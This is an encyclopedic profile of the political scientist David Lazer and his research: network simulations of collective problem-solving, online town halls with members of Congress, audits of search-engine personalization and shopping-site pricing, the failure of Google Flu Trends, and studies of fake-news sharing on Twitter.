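# David Lazer: career and research in computational social science

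## From political science at Harvard to a joint post at Northeastern

David Lazer is a political scientist who holds a joint post in political science and computer science at Northeastern University in Boston. He helped found computational social science, the study of society using large digital records, simulations and online experiments. Most earlier quantitative social science relied on surveys and official statistics, which capture what people report about themselves at one moment and rarely show who talks to whom. Lazer studies how groups pool information, how citizens deal with their representatives, how falsehoods spread, and how search engines and social media platforms shape what people see.

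Lazer earned a BA in economics from Wesleyan University in 1988 and a doctorate in political science from the University of Michigan in 1996, according to his Northeastern University biography. He then lectured in Princeton's politics department until 1998, when he became an assistant professor at Harvard's public policy school, the Kennedy School. He was promoted to associate professor in 2003 and stayed until 2009.

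Little of his work in his first years there looks like computer science. He edited a book on DNA evidence in criminal justice, and the 2008 papers in Northeastern University's publication list are about international regulation, voluntary knowledge sharing, and friendship and political opinion. The friendship project shows why he came to want other kinds of data. Friends tend to agree about politics, but a single survey cannot show whether they influenced each other or chose each other for their views. Lazer, Brian Rubineau and colleagues therefore repeatedly questioned a cohort of students about their opinions and ties. The students' views drifted towards those of their friends, and there was little sign that they had picked friends by politics. The cohort was small, and nobody could have repeated the questionnaires across a whole city.

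### A simulation of groups that solve problems

One way to get around the shortage of data was to simulate a group on a computer. In 2007 Lazer and Allan Friedman, then a doctoral student at the Kennedy School, published *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. They asked whether a group solves problems better when everyone can immediately see what everyone else has found. In the title, "exploration" means searching for new solutions, and "exploitation" means using solutions that somebody already has.

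Their model has 100 agents. Each holds a string of 20 zeros and ones, which stands for one possible solution, so there are 2^20 (a little over a million) solutions in all. The rule for scoring a string comes from evolutionary biology, where it goes by the name of the NK model. Each of the N digits makes a contribution that depends on its own value and on the values of K other digits, and the score is the average contribution:

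score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

When K = 0, the digits do not interact, so an agent can improve them one at a time and will end at the single best string. Lazer and Friedman's main runs used N = 20 and K = 5. With these settings, changing one digit also alters the contribution of every digit that depends on it. This creates many local peaks, which are strings that no single change can improve even though better strings exist.

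In each round an agent goes through the same steps:

1. It compares its score with the scores of its neighbours in the network.
2. If any neighbour has a higher score, it copies the best neighbour's whole string.
3. If no neighbour does, it flips one of its own digits at random and keeps the change only if its score rises.

An agent with a better neighbour therefore does no searching of its own in that round, and most of the results follow from this.

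A toy version with four agents and three digits shows how. The string 111 has the highest score, 10. The string 000 scores 6, and changing any one of its digits lowers the score, to 4 for 010, 3 for 100 and 2 for 001. The string 011 scores 5. In the fully connected network, every agent sees all the others. In the line, A sees only B, B sees A and C, C sees B and D, and D sees only C.

| Agent | Start | Fully connected, after one round | Line, after one round |
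|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000 (6) | 000 (6) | 000 (6) |
| B | 010 (4) | 000 (6) | 000 (6) |
| C | 001 (2) | 000 (6) | 011 (5) |
| D | 011 (5) | 000 (6) | 111 (10) one time in three, otherwise 011 (5) |

The fully connected group reaches an average of 6 in one round and then stops improving, because all four agents are on the same local peak. The line is behind at this point in two runs out of three, with an average of 5.5. But D can see only C's string, not A's, and C is doing worse, so D searches alone. One of its three possible flips leads to 111. If it misses, it gets a second try in round two, because 000 has reached only B by then and C's string, 011, is no better than D's own. The chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. Once D has the best string, the others copy it one after another over the next three rounds. The line's expected final score is therefore about 8.2,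 while the fully connected group always ends at 6.

The full simulation behaved the same way. Networks that spread information fast led early and then stopped improving, while slow ones such as the line did better in the end because they kept a variety of solutions for longer. If the group had to stop partway, moderately connected networks did best. On simple problems, which have no local peaks to get stuck on, fast communication did not hurt the final result.

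It is less clear how far this holds for people. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex search problem. They found that fast networks did better, even on a problem of a kind that should have favoured slow ones. People do not follow the copying rule strictly, and some go on exploring when a neighbour is ahead. In 2016, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic showed by simulation that slow networks do better if agents copy the most successful neighbour, while fast networks do better if agents copy the most common solution. The 2007 result is therefore best read as conditional on how people learn from each other.

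Lazer later tested the idea on people himself. With Ethan Bernstein and Jesse Shore, he asked groups of three to find short routes through a set of cities (*How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, 2018). People who never saw each other's routes produced the best single answers but a poor average. Constant contact raised the average, but the groups missed some of the best answers. Groups with occasional contact kept most of both advantages. This supports the trade-off but suggests that the timing of contact may matter as much as the shape of the network.

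### Online town halls with members of Congress

While the simulation was in progress, Lazer was running a field experiment with two other political scientists, Michael Neblo of Ohio State University and Kevin Esterling of the University of California, Riverside. In the summer of 2006 they persuaded twelve members of the US House of Representatives to discuss immigration policy online with small groups of their constituents. The 19 sessions had about 20 participants each. In 2008 they added one large session, in which 175 people discussed the treatment of detainees with a senator.

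Constituents typed in questions, a neutral moderator passed them on, and the member answered by voice, with captions. Afterwards the participants could talk among themselves in a chat room. The team had randomly assigned people to three groups. One received background reading and an invitation to the session, another received only the reading, and a control group received neither. Random assignment matters because the people who choose to attend an ordinary town hall are often those who already support the politician or follow the issue. But some of those invited never turned up, and comparing the people who came with everyone else would have reintroduced self-selection, so the team worked out a separate statistical method to correct for it.

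The first result, which Esterling, Neblo and Lazer reported in *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics* (2011), was that participants learned a good deal about immigration policy, mostly from attention they paid to the subject outside the experiment. An upcoming conversation with their representative gave them a reason to read up. How much they learned did not depend on how much they had known beforehand.

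William Minozzi, with Neblo, Esterling and Lazer, then studied persuasion in a 2015 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Participants moved towards the member's position on the policy under discussion, rated the member's personal qualities more highly, and became more likely to vote for the member. Their opinions on issues that hardly came up in the sessions did not change, which counts against the idea that they had simply become more favourable to all the member's positions. The effects were not confined to people from the member's own party. In a 2009 report published with the researchers, the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, found that members' net approval among participants rose from +29 before the sessions to +47 after. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons.

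Neblo, Esterling, Lazer and two colleagues found in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* (2010) that willingness to take part was much wider than implied by an influential view in political science, which held that most Americans dislike politics and would rather leave it to others. Willingness was often strongest among people put off by ordinary party politics, including younger and poorer people. Neblo, Esterling and Lazer also made the case to a general audience. Northeastern University's *21st Century Democracy* describes as "mostly wrong" the common belief that voters cannot be persuaded and that serious conversation with them therefore wastes a politician's time.

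The book that came out of the project, *Politics with the People: Building a Directly Representative Democracy* (2018), proposes making such sessions a regular part of a representative's work, so that citizens have a say between elections. The experiments show that a session can work, but they leave more doubt about the proposal as a whole. The twelve House members had all volunteered, the House sessions dealt with one issue, and nobody knows whether politicians would still accept a neutral moderator once the format became routine and an opponent was watching.

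### The case for computational social science

The town halls were experiments conducted online. In February 2009 Lazer and 14 co-authors, including the computer scientist Alex Pentland, the physicist Albert-László Barabási and the political scientist Gary King, published a broader argument in *Science* under the title *Computational Social Science*. The article also circulates under a longer title, *Life in the Network: The Coming Age of Computational Social Science*, which is the one used in Northeastern University's list.

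The article started from the observation that people now leave records of much of what they do, through email, phone calls, card payments and web searches. Researchers could use these records to follow whole networks of people over months or years, whereas earlier studies of relationships had mostly asked individuals once. The article cited existing examples, such as phone records that show the pattern of contact across a society and wearable badges that register who stands near whom in an office. For a problem like the one in Lazer's student cohort, such data could in principle show both the ties and how they changed.

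But the work was going on mainly inside internet companies and government agencies. Lazer and his co-authors feared that it would stay there, or that a few privileged academics would gain access to private data and publish results that nobody else could check. They also saw obstacles in universities, where social scientists lacked the computing skills and secure facilities, and ethics boards lacked the technical knowledge to judge the risks. Privacy worried them most, partly because one dramatic breach could lead to rules that would stifle the field.

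Eleven years later Lazer led a second article in *Science*, *Computational Social Science: Obstacles and Opportunities* (2020), again with 14 co-authors, four of whom had also co-written the first. By then the field had its own conferences and a large literature, but universities still hired and promoted by department and gave scholars little reason to combine social science and computing. The most valuable data still belonged to companies, which granted access on their own terms and could withdraw it. The data researchers did get came from systems designed for other purposes, so an apparent change in users' behavior might reflect a change in the platform. Ethical rules had not kept up with the field. The article proposed common guidelines for work with industry, new and secure infrastructure for sharing data, and university rewards for joint work.

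Lazer and his co-authors had already feared much of this in 2009. The later article reports, in effect, that their warnings had gone unheeded, and it is more specific about money and organisation. Leading members of the field wrote it to say what the field needs, so readers should allow for their stake in the field.

### Northeastern

Northeastern hired Lazer in 2009 as an associate professor in both political science and computer science. It made him full professor in 2012, Distinguished Professor in 2014 and University Distinguished Professor in 2019, according to the employment history in the National Academy of Public Administration's *David Lazer*. The last title is the highest honour the university can give a faculty member, according to Northeastern Global News' *Expert in network science and politics appointed University Distinguished Professor at Northeastern*. The joint post made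 him a colleague of the computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, with whom he later tested search engines.

He was founding co-director of Northeastern's NULab for Texts, Maps, and Networks, which took its present name, the NULab for Digital Humanities and Computational Social Science, in the academic year 2024–25. A member of the lab told Northeastern Global News that the old name was cumbersome because people always had to explain what it meant (*Newly renamed NULab blends computer and social sciences*, 2025).

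Lazer continued the line of work that had begun with the town halls by co-founding Volunteer Science, a website where anyone with an internet connection can take part in social science experiments. Northeastern University's *Volunteer Science* names Lazer, Stefano Balietti and Christoph Riedl as its principal investigators and gives the reasons for running experiments online. Laboratory studies draw most of their subjects from rich Western countries, and group experiments need many people at once, which is expensive to arrange in person. A website can reach a wider range of people and link one person's results across several experiments. But researchers give up control over who the subjects are and how carefully they pay attention, so the team set out to repeat known studies in psychology, economics and networks to see whether they got the same results. The platform had run 14 experiments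 and 12 survey-based studies when that account was written. It became a separate company in 2019, according to Radford, a sociologist who joined Lazer's group in 2014 and helped set up the platform.

That group, the Lazer Lab, shares code publicly, including a template for running the prisoner's dilemma (a standard game about cooperation) on Volunteer Science, another for collecting Facebook data from participants there, and the materials behind a study of false news on Twitter.

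The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress created to give nonpartisan advice on how government works, elected Lazer as one of its 51 new fellows in 2019. The data company Clarivate put him on its 2025 list of highly cited researchers, meant for scholars in the top 1% of their field. He has been a reviewing editor for *Science*, an associate editor of the journals *Social Networks* and *Network Science*, and a board member of the international association for social network analysis.

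Besides his professorship he held the following posts in late 2026, most of which appear in the Shorenstein Center's *David Lazer*.

| Body | His role | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| NULab for Digital Humanities and Computational Social Science | Co-director | Supports research and teaching with digital methods at Northeastern |
| Institute for Information, the Internet, and Democracy (IIID) | Co-director | Studies how digital technology affects its users and democratic institutions |
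| National Internet Observatory | Lead investigator | Collects data on online behaviour from consenting volunteers, for use by researchers |
| Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50) | Co-founder and co-leader | Surveys people in all 50 US states |
| Coalition for Independent Technology Research | Founding board member | Defends researchers' freedom to study technology companies |
| Network Science Institute | Faculty member | Runs research and training on networks at Northeastern |
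| Institute for Quantitative Social Science | Research fellow | Supports data-based social research at Harvard |
| Shorenstein Center | Faculty affiliate | Studies media and politics at the Harvard Kennedy School |

Some profiles, such as Tech Policy Press' *David Lazer*, call him co-director of the Internet Democracy Initiative, which is almost certainly an earlier name for the IIID. Tech Policy Press' *John Wihbey* lists Wihbey, a professor of media at Northeastern, as co-founder of the initiative, and the Burnes Center for Social Change's *John Wihbey* lists him as co-founder of the institute. The initiative's website lists a series of talks on misinformation that the institute now sponsors with the Shorenstein Center. IIID's *Reclaiming the Internet* announces one of those talks for November 2026, and the institute's site still links to a social media account with the initiative's initials.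 The new name was in use by March 2026, the date of the institute's entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide.

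## Testing search engines from outside, with Wilson, Mislove and Robertson

In 2009 Lazer and his co-authors warned that companies would keep the most useful data to themselves. An algorithm audit partly avoids this problem. Researchers test a commercial system without access to its code, by feeding it chosen inputs or collecting the output that real users receive. Lazer took up the method at Northeastern with his colleagues Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, and later with a doctoral student, Ronald Robertson.

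Wilson and Mislove study online platforms by measuring what the platforms do. Northeastern University listed both as assistant professors of computer and information science in 2014. Wilson led the work on shopping sites and co-wrote all of Lazer's audits described here. By 2023 he was an associate professor in the university's Khoury College of Computer Sciences. Mislove co-wrote the studies of 2013, 2014 and 2015, and later served in the Biden White House as deputy US chief technology officer for privacy. Robertson studied biased search rankings with the psychologist Robert Epstein before earning his doctorate in network science at Northeastern. He is the lead author of the political audits, and by 2022 held posts at both Stanford and Northeastern.

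### How an audit isolates personalization

Two people who type the same query can get different results for reasons that have nothing to do with who they are. The search engine may have updated its index between the two searches, two data centres may hold slightly different copies of it, or the company may be trying out a new ranking on some of its users. In 2013 Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, set out a procedure for separating such noise from personalization. Aniko Hannak was then a doctoral student at Northeastern, and Lazer, Mislove and Wilson were among her co-authors. The procedure runs as follows:

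1. Create test accounts that are alike except for one trait, such as the age on the profile.
2. Add a twin, an account identical to one of the others.
3. Send the same query from every account at the same moment, to the same data centre and from neighbouring internet addresses.
4. Wait 11 minutes before the next query. Google's results still reflected the previous search for about ten minutes, so that someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters" got pages about shops in Hawaii.
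5. Compare the lists of results.

The team compared lists by overlap and edit distance. Overlap is the number of results that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. Edit distance is the number of changes (insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbours) needed to turn one list into the other. The following invented example has four results per page, with location as the trait under test.

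| Account | Results, in order | Overlap with the first account | Edit distance from the first account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | A, B, C, D | | |
| Boston, twin | A, B, D, C | 4/4 = 1 | 1 |
| Los Angeles | A, C, B, E | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2 |

The Los Angeles list differs from the Boston list in two ways, with B and C swapped and E in place of D. But the twin's list also differs from the first Boston list by one swap, and since nothing distinguishes the two Boston accounts, a distance of 1 is noise. Location accounts for the one further change and the fall in overlap from 1 to 0.6. Noise varies from one search to the next, so a single query proves little, and the team averaged over 120 queries repeated daily for a week.

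Comparisons without a twin can give much larger estimates of personalization. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) cites an earlier test in which only 53% of results appeared in both personalized and unpersonalized searches. That test got its unpersonalized results through Startpage, a separate search service, and Tor, which relays traffic through computers elsewhere. The 47% that differed therefore probably includes differences caused by location and by the service itself.

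### What Google personalized in 2012

Hannak's team first paid 200 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to run 80 searches each while logged in to their own Google accounts. A relay server simultaneously sent the same queries from two new accounts with almost no history. The real users' results differed from a new account's 11.7% more often than the new accounts' results differed from each other, and the team attributed this excess to personalization. The excess was smallest at the top of the page. Results varied most for searches about companies and political topics, and hardly at all for factual searches such as "what is gout". The 11.7% figure is a lower bound, because the relay worked only with unencrypted searches, for which Google switched off some personalization.

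The team then used test accounts to find which traits changed the results. Logging in left the set of links almost unchanged but moved about two of them. Searching from another US state replaced about one result per page. Browser, operating system, age and gender had no measurable effect. An account's history had none either, though the team had expected it to matter. To imitate members of different income, age, education and ethnic groups, 20 accounts spent a week searching for, clicking on or visiting the websites those groups favour. They got the same results as an account with no history.

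This bears on the "filter bubble", a term the activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011. He feared that an algorithm would learn people's preferences and then hide whatever did not fit them. If past behaviour does not change the results, search cannot build a bubble in that way. A week is a short time to build up a history, though. Hannak and colleagues also stressed that an audit can find personalization but cannot prove its absence, since some untested trait may matter. Google later gave a similar account, telling the broadcaster CNBC that it used only a person's location and the immediate context of the previous search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google admits it’s using very limited personalization in search results*. Lazer, Mislove and Wilson (2017) extended the work to 100 users of Microsoft's Bing in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* and put personalization there at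 15.8% of results.

### Prices on shopping sites

Like search engines, online shops have reason to show people what they want, but they may also gain by tailoring results to what each person will pay. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak, Soeller and colleagues applied the method to ten general retailers and six travel sites. They distinguished price discrimination, in which two people see different prices for the same item, from price steering, in which the site ranks more expensive items higher for one of them.

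Three hundred Mechanical Turk workers ran the searches, and the team found signs of one practice or the other on nine of the 16 sites. Some prices differed by hundreds of dollars. But real people differ in too many ways for such data to show what caused the differences, so the team again used accounts it had created. Some travel sites let customers reserve without paying and cancel later, so the team could give its accounts a booking history on those sites.

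| Site | What set off the difference | Effect in spring 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets, Orbitz | Logging in | About 5% of hotels were cheaper, by $12 on average |
| Travelocity | Using an iPhone or iPad browser | About 5% of hotels were cheaper, by about $15 |
| Home Depot | Using a mobile browser | More expensive products came first; on Android about 6% of prices also differed, by some 41 cents |
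| Priceline | Past clicks and bookings | Hotels came in a different order, unrelated to price |
| Expedia, Hotels.com | Random assignment to a group | Some groups saw more expensive hotels first |

On Expedia, the control account and its twin never matched, yet an account using Chrome matched one using Firefox. The team guessed that Expedia was sorting visitors at random into groups according to their cookies, the small files by which a site recognises a browser. A browser that deleted its cookies after every query did jump from group to group. The steering was real, but it did not depend on anything Expedia knew about the customer. Without the twin, the researchers could easily have reported that Expedia based its prices on the customer's browser.

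Expedia confirmed the random tests but disputed the price differences that real users had seen on rental cars, and could not explain them. Orbitz confirmed its members' discounts and objected to the draft's description of price discrimination as "anti-consumer", which the researchers removed. The researchers could not explain why real users of Sears and the computer retailer Newegg saw differences that none of the test accounts reproduced.

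### Location

Location was the strongest influence in the Google study, and it could matter politically because Americans' income, race and vote vary considerably with where they live. For *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues sent false GPS coordinates to the mobile version of Google to simulate searches from 59 places: 22 US states, 22 counties in Ohio, and 15 voting districts about a mile apart in and around Cleveland. The 240 queries covered local services, politicians' names and controversial topics such as abortion.

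After the team accounted for noise, 18% to 34% of results for local queries such as "hospital" changed with location, and the differences grew with distance. For politicians and controversial topics, the differences were so close to the noise level that the team hesitated to call them personalization. The researchers also checked 25 demographic characteristics of the Cleveland districts, including income and ethnic make-up, and none explained which districts got similar results. Local results were also far noisier than in 2012. Identical searches made from the same place at the same time often returned different results, and the team could not explain why.

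### Political searches on people's own computers

Political personalization might depend on a user's real history, which test accounts lack. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, therefore moved the audit into people's own browsers. In the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, they recruited 187 Americans online to answer a survey and install a browser extension. The extension ran 21 queries, such as "Donald Trump" and "republican", and the searches that Google suggested for each. Each search ran simultaneously in a normal window and in a private one that withholds the user's cookies. Both windows share the computer's location, so the comparison isolates personalization based on cookies and accounts.

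Across 15,337 queries, personalization was low. It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google and did not differ significantly by party. People with weak opinions of Trump, for or against, saw the most personalization, and the study did not explain why. The sample leaned left, and only 22% viewed Trump positively.

This design measures how much a page changes and not in which direction. Two people could receive equally altered pages, one tilted left and the other right. To measure direction, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, built a partisan audience score for websites, using Twitter accounts that they had matched to registered voters:

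score = (r − d) / (r + d)

Here r is the proportion of Republicans in the panel who shared links to the site, and d is the same proportion for Democrats. The score runs from −1 (only Democrats shared it) to +1 (only Republicans did). Fox News scores 0.608, as it would if, say, 41% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats had shared it: (0.41 − 0.10) / (0.41 + 0.10) = 0.31 / 0.51 ≈ 0.608. Republicans in the panel were about four times as likely as Democrats to share a Fox link. The New York Times scores −0.260, which means Democrats were about 1.7 times as likely as Republicans to share a link to it. The researchers left out sites with fewer than 50 shares.

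With this score they found little evidence of a filter bubble in search pages from 187 people recruited after the inauguration. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those at the top. Later audits by other teams broadly agree. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of the 2020 US elections, reviews earlier work and concludes that fears of bubbles in search are overstated, but notes some evidence of a modest left lean. A lean that everyone sees is a different problem from a bubble. A score below zero also does not by itself show bias, because it measures who shares a site, not what the site publishes.

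### What people see and what they choose

Both 2018 studies used queries that the researchers had picked. For the next study, Robertson's team recorded what people saw when they ran their own searches. The team published the results in *Nature* as *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023). Northeastern University reported that the published samples were 275 people around the 2018 US elections and 418 around the 2020 elections, with more than 328,000 pages of search results in total. The figures below come from the preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022), whose samples differ slightly.

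The extension recorded the links Google showed people (exposure), the sites they visited within a minute of seeing the results (follows), and all the sites they visited by any route (overall engagement). The team then subtracted the average news score for strong Democrats from the average for strong Republicans.

| | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 | Unreliable news, 2018 | Unreliable news, 2020 |
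|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure on Google | 0.062 | 0.037 | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Follows from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| Overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 | 3.03% | 1.86% |

In 2020 the gap in exposure was about the distance between The Washington Post and The New York Times, and the gap in engagement matched the distance between Fox News and Breitbart, a site further to the right. The percentages for unreliable news are harder to compare, because the exposure row counts result pages with at least one unreliable site. About 12% of participants accounted for 90% of all visits to unreliable news.

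The small differences in exposure largely disappeared once the team controlled for demographics and search queries. Strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning links than independents did, while strong Democrats showed no comparable difference. The researchers concluded that people's contact with partisan and unreliable news depends more on their own choices than on Google's algorithm.

For exposure, this is the best evidence against the filter bubble in search, because it rests on what real people saw in ordinary use. "Choice" describes the other findings less precisely. Overall engagement includes visits that began on Facebook or another platform with its own algorithm. And when a person types a loaded question and gets a matching answer, the search engine has contributed to that match, even if everyone else who typed the question would get the same page. Katherine Ognyanova, a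 co-author at Rutgers, said the findings do not let "platforms like Google off the hook", according to Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*

The samples are the main weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google* called them "exceedingly small" compared with Google's user base. People who let researchers watch their browsing may also differ from other users, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Lazer's National Internet Observatory later used the same approach with a larger panel.

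The partisan audience score has weaknesses too, since it gives every article on a site the same number. Green, McCabe and colleagues, including Lazer, argue that partisans pick out congenial stories from many kinds of outlets, so a score for the whole site can misdescribe what they read. If Republicans click on a New York Times article that embarrasses a Democrat, the score counts it as left-leaning news. In *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search* (2019), Hu, Jiang and colleagues, including Robertson and Wilson, found that the short extracts Google prints under its links generally used more partisan language than the pages they came from.

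### Biased rankings and warnings against them

Audits can show what a search engine displays, but experiments are needed to test whether it changes anyone's mind. In 2015, Epstein and Robertson reported that undecided voters who used a search engine with a biased ranking moved towards the candidate it favoured, a shift they called the search engine manipulation effect. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), they worked with Lazer and Wilson to test ways to reduce the effect, using a mock search engine and 3,600 people in 39 countries.

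With no warning, the number of people who supported the favoured candidate rose by 39% after they had searched, so for every 100 supporters before, there were 139 afterwards. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced the rise to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. The effect disappeared only when results for the two candidates alternated down the page.

Epstein has drawn much larger conclusions from this research. In 2019 he told a US Senate subcommittee that bias in Google's results had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, which Google denied. His estimate applies a laboratory effect to a national electorate. People in the experiments knew little about the candidates and had no other source of information, whereas American voters in 2016 had heard about both candidates for more than a year. His evidence about Google's actual results came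 from only 95 volunteers. The 2017 experiment does not support his claim about votes, because the researchers created the bias themselves.

How the effect works is also in doubt. Tim Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, gave people equal numbers of results for and against a position and varied only the order. Attitudes changed no more under a biased order than under a neutral one, which suggests that people may be responding to the balance of what they read rather than to rank itself. Epstein and a colleague have since extended the original design to subjects other than elections in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, which they call a close replication, though it is not an independent one.

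### Newer audits

Every result from 2012 to 2020 describes a system that its owner has since changed, so the methods have held up better than the specific findings. Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi used test accounts to study TikTok during the 2024 US election, and found that it pushed anti-Democratic videos to Democratic-leaning accounts, according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. The Google audits did not find a partisan difference of this kind. It is not a filter bubble, since the accounts received more of what Democratic users would presumably dislike. TikTok's main feed needs no query, so its algorithm has more influence over what people see than a search engine's does.

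Google now often prints an AI-written summary above its links. The Pew Research Center (2025) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults, much as Robertson's extension had done, and found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The two kinds of page came from different kinds of searches, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference. Still, when fewer people click, exposure matters more relative to engagement than it did in 2020.

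In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Desheng Hu, Hannak, Wilson and colleagues (2025) checked the content of Google's answers to 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care. When a results page showed both an AI summary and one of Google's older extracted answers, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. The researchers had to compare what the answers meant because overlap and edit distance, which compare lists of links, cannot detect a contradiction between two paragraphs.

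## What records of online behaviour showed

Most computational social science relies on digital traces, the records people leave when they use phones, websites and platforms, rather than on data that researchers generate through audits. Lazer's best-known warning about digital traces concerns influenza.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figures, but with a delay of about two weeks. According to *Social media*, a review of ways to track outbreaks, Google checked how closely each of 50 million common queries had followed the CDC's past figures, then built a linear model from the best 45. Early reports put the model's accuracy at 97%.

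In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends was predicting more than twice as many doctor visits as the CDC. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in March 2014, Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani found that the overestimates had begun well before that winter. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and by more than half in the 2011–12 season.

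The article named two causes. One was "big data hubris", the assumption that large amounts of data can replace careful measurement. Google had searched 50 million queries for ones that fitted 1,152 data points. If one query in a million followed the flu by coincidence, 50 would match, more than the model needed. Queries about high school basketball did fit, because the season runs through the winter, and Google's engineers removed them by hand. The model was partly detecting winter, and it missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

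The other cause was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it reported that it had begun to suggest further search terms, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Either change could increase flu searches even if flu cases did not rise. Searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, since Google never published the system's 45 queries and outsiders could not rebuild the model.

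Lazer and his co-authors then tried something much simpler, a forecast from the CDC's own figures for earlier weeks and the time of year.

| Model | Average error, in percentage points of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Earlier CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Even three-week-old CDC data did better than Google Flu Trends. But combining the two gave an error a quarter lower than the CDC data alone, so the searches did contain useful information. When Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze wrote in about the promise of Twitter data, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Twitter* (2014), that the faults of Flu Trends were not inherent to the field.

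Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019) calls the system's bad reputation "probably misplaced", because the 2014 critique followed an anomalous season with much larger errors than before. This is a fair point about the size of the errors, but it does less to explain why they were in the same direction for two years.

### Matching Twitter accounts to voters

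Twitter posts have a different gap: they rarely show the age, race or party of the person posting. Lazer's group filled it by linking accounts to voter registration records, which are available to researchers in the United States. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, describe how the group built the panel:

1. From a random 10% of all tweets, the group picked out 290 million accounts that had posted between January 2014 and March 2017.
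2. It took names and locations from the accounts.
3. It compared the names with a national voter file from the data company TargetSmart.
4. Where a name was rare enough, it checked the location, and accepted the match only if one person of that name lived in that city or state in both sets of records.

Someone with a rare name, such as an invented Agnieszka Holloway of Toledo, would probably get into the panel, while a John Smith of Chicago would not. The rule excludes many bots and organisations, but also people who tweet under a pseudonym. The full panel has more than 1.5 million members. White users are overrepresented, Hispanic and Asian users are underrepresented, and members are younger than registered voters in general. The file contains no party registration for 20 states, so the group relies on TargetSmart's estimate of each person's party there. In the other states, the estimate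 matches the registration of 94% of registered Democrats and Republicans.

### Who shared fake news in 2016

The group's first major use of the panel was a study of fake news. In *The Science of Fake News* (2018), Lazer and 15 co-authors defined fake news as fabricated information that looks like news but comes from outlets without the editorial procedures meant to ensure accuracy. This definition lets researchers classify a few hundred websites instead of checking millions of stories, although an accurate story on such a site still counts as fake. Lazer and his co-authors also noted that hardly anyone had studied the longer-term effect of fake news on political behaviour.

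In *Fake News on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, published in *Science* in 2019, Nir Grinberg, Kenneth Joseph, Lisa Friedland, Briony Swire-Thompson and Lazer studied a pilot panel of 16,442 accounts. They could not see people's screens, so they estimated exposure from the posts of the accounts each person followed. By this estimate, about 5% of the political links that reached the panel came from fake news sites. One percent of the members accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news, and 0.1%, or 16 people, accounted for about 80% of the sharing. Conservatives, older people and those who followed political news closely were the most likely to encounter fake news.

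Sixteen people are too few to say much about heavy sharers as a group. *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter* (2024), by Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, found similar concentration in a far larger sample from the 2020 election, where 2,107 of 664,391 panel members, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news. Older women were prominent among these supersharers, and the group seemed to retweet manually rather than automatically.

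### The proposed limit on posting

If so few people do most of the sharing, a platform could reduce fake news without judging individual stories. Lazer suggested that social media companies may need to limit how often users can post, according to Northeastern University. In a simulation in the 2019 article, a cap of 20 political links per person per day would have removed 32% of the links to fake news sites and less than 1% of the content posted by everyone outside the group of heaviest sharers.

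A cap of this kind applies equally to left and right, and does not require anyone to decide what is true. But it would also restrict reporters and campaigners who post a lot of accurate information, and people could get around it by opening a second account. The simulation assumed that people would not change their behaviour, and even then two-thirds of the fake news links remained. A platform that earns money from activity also has little reason to restrict its most active users.

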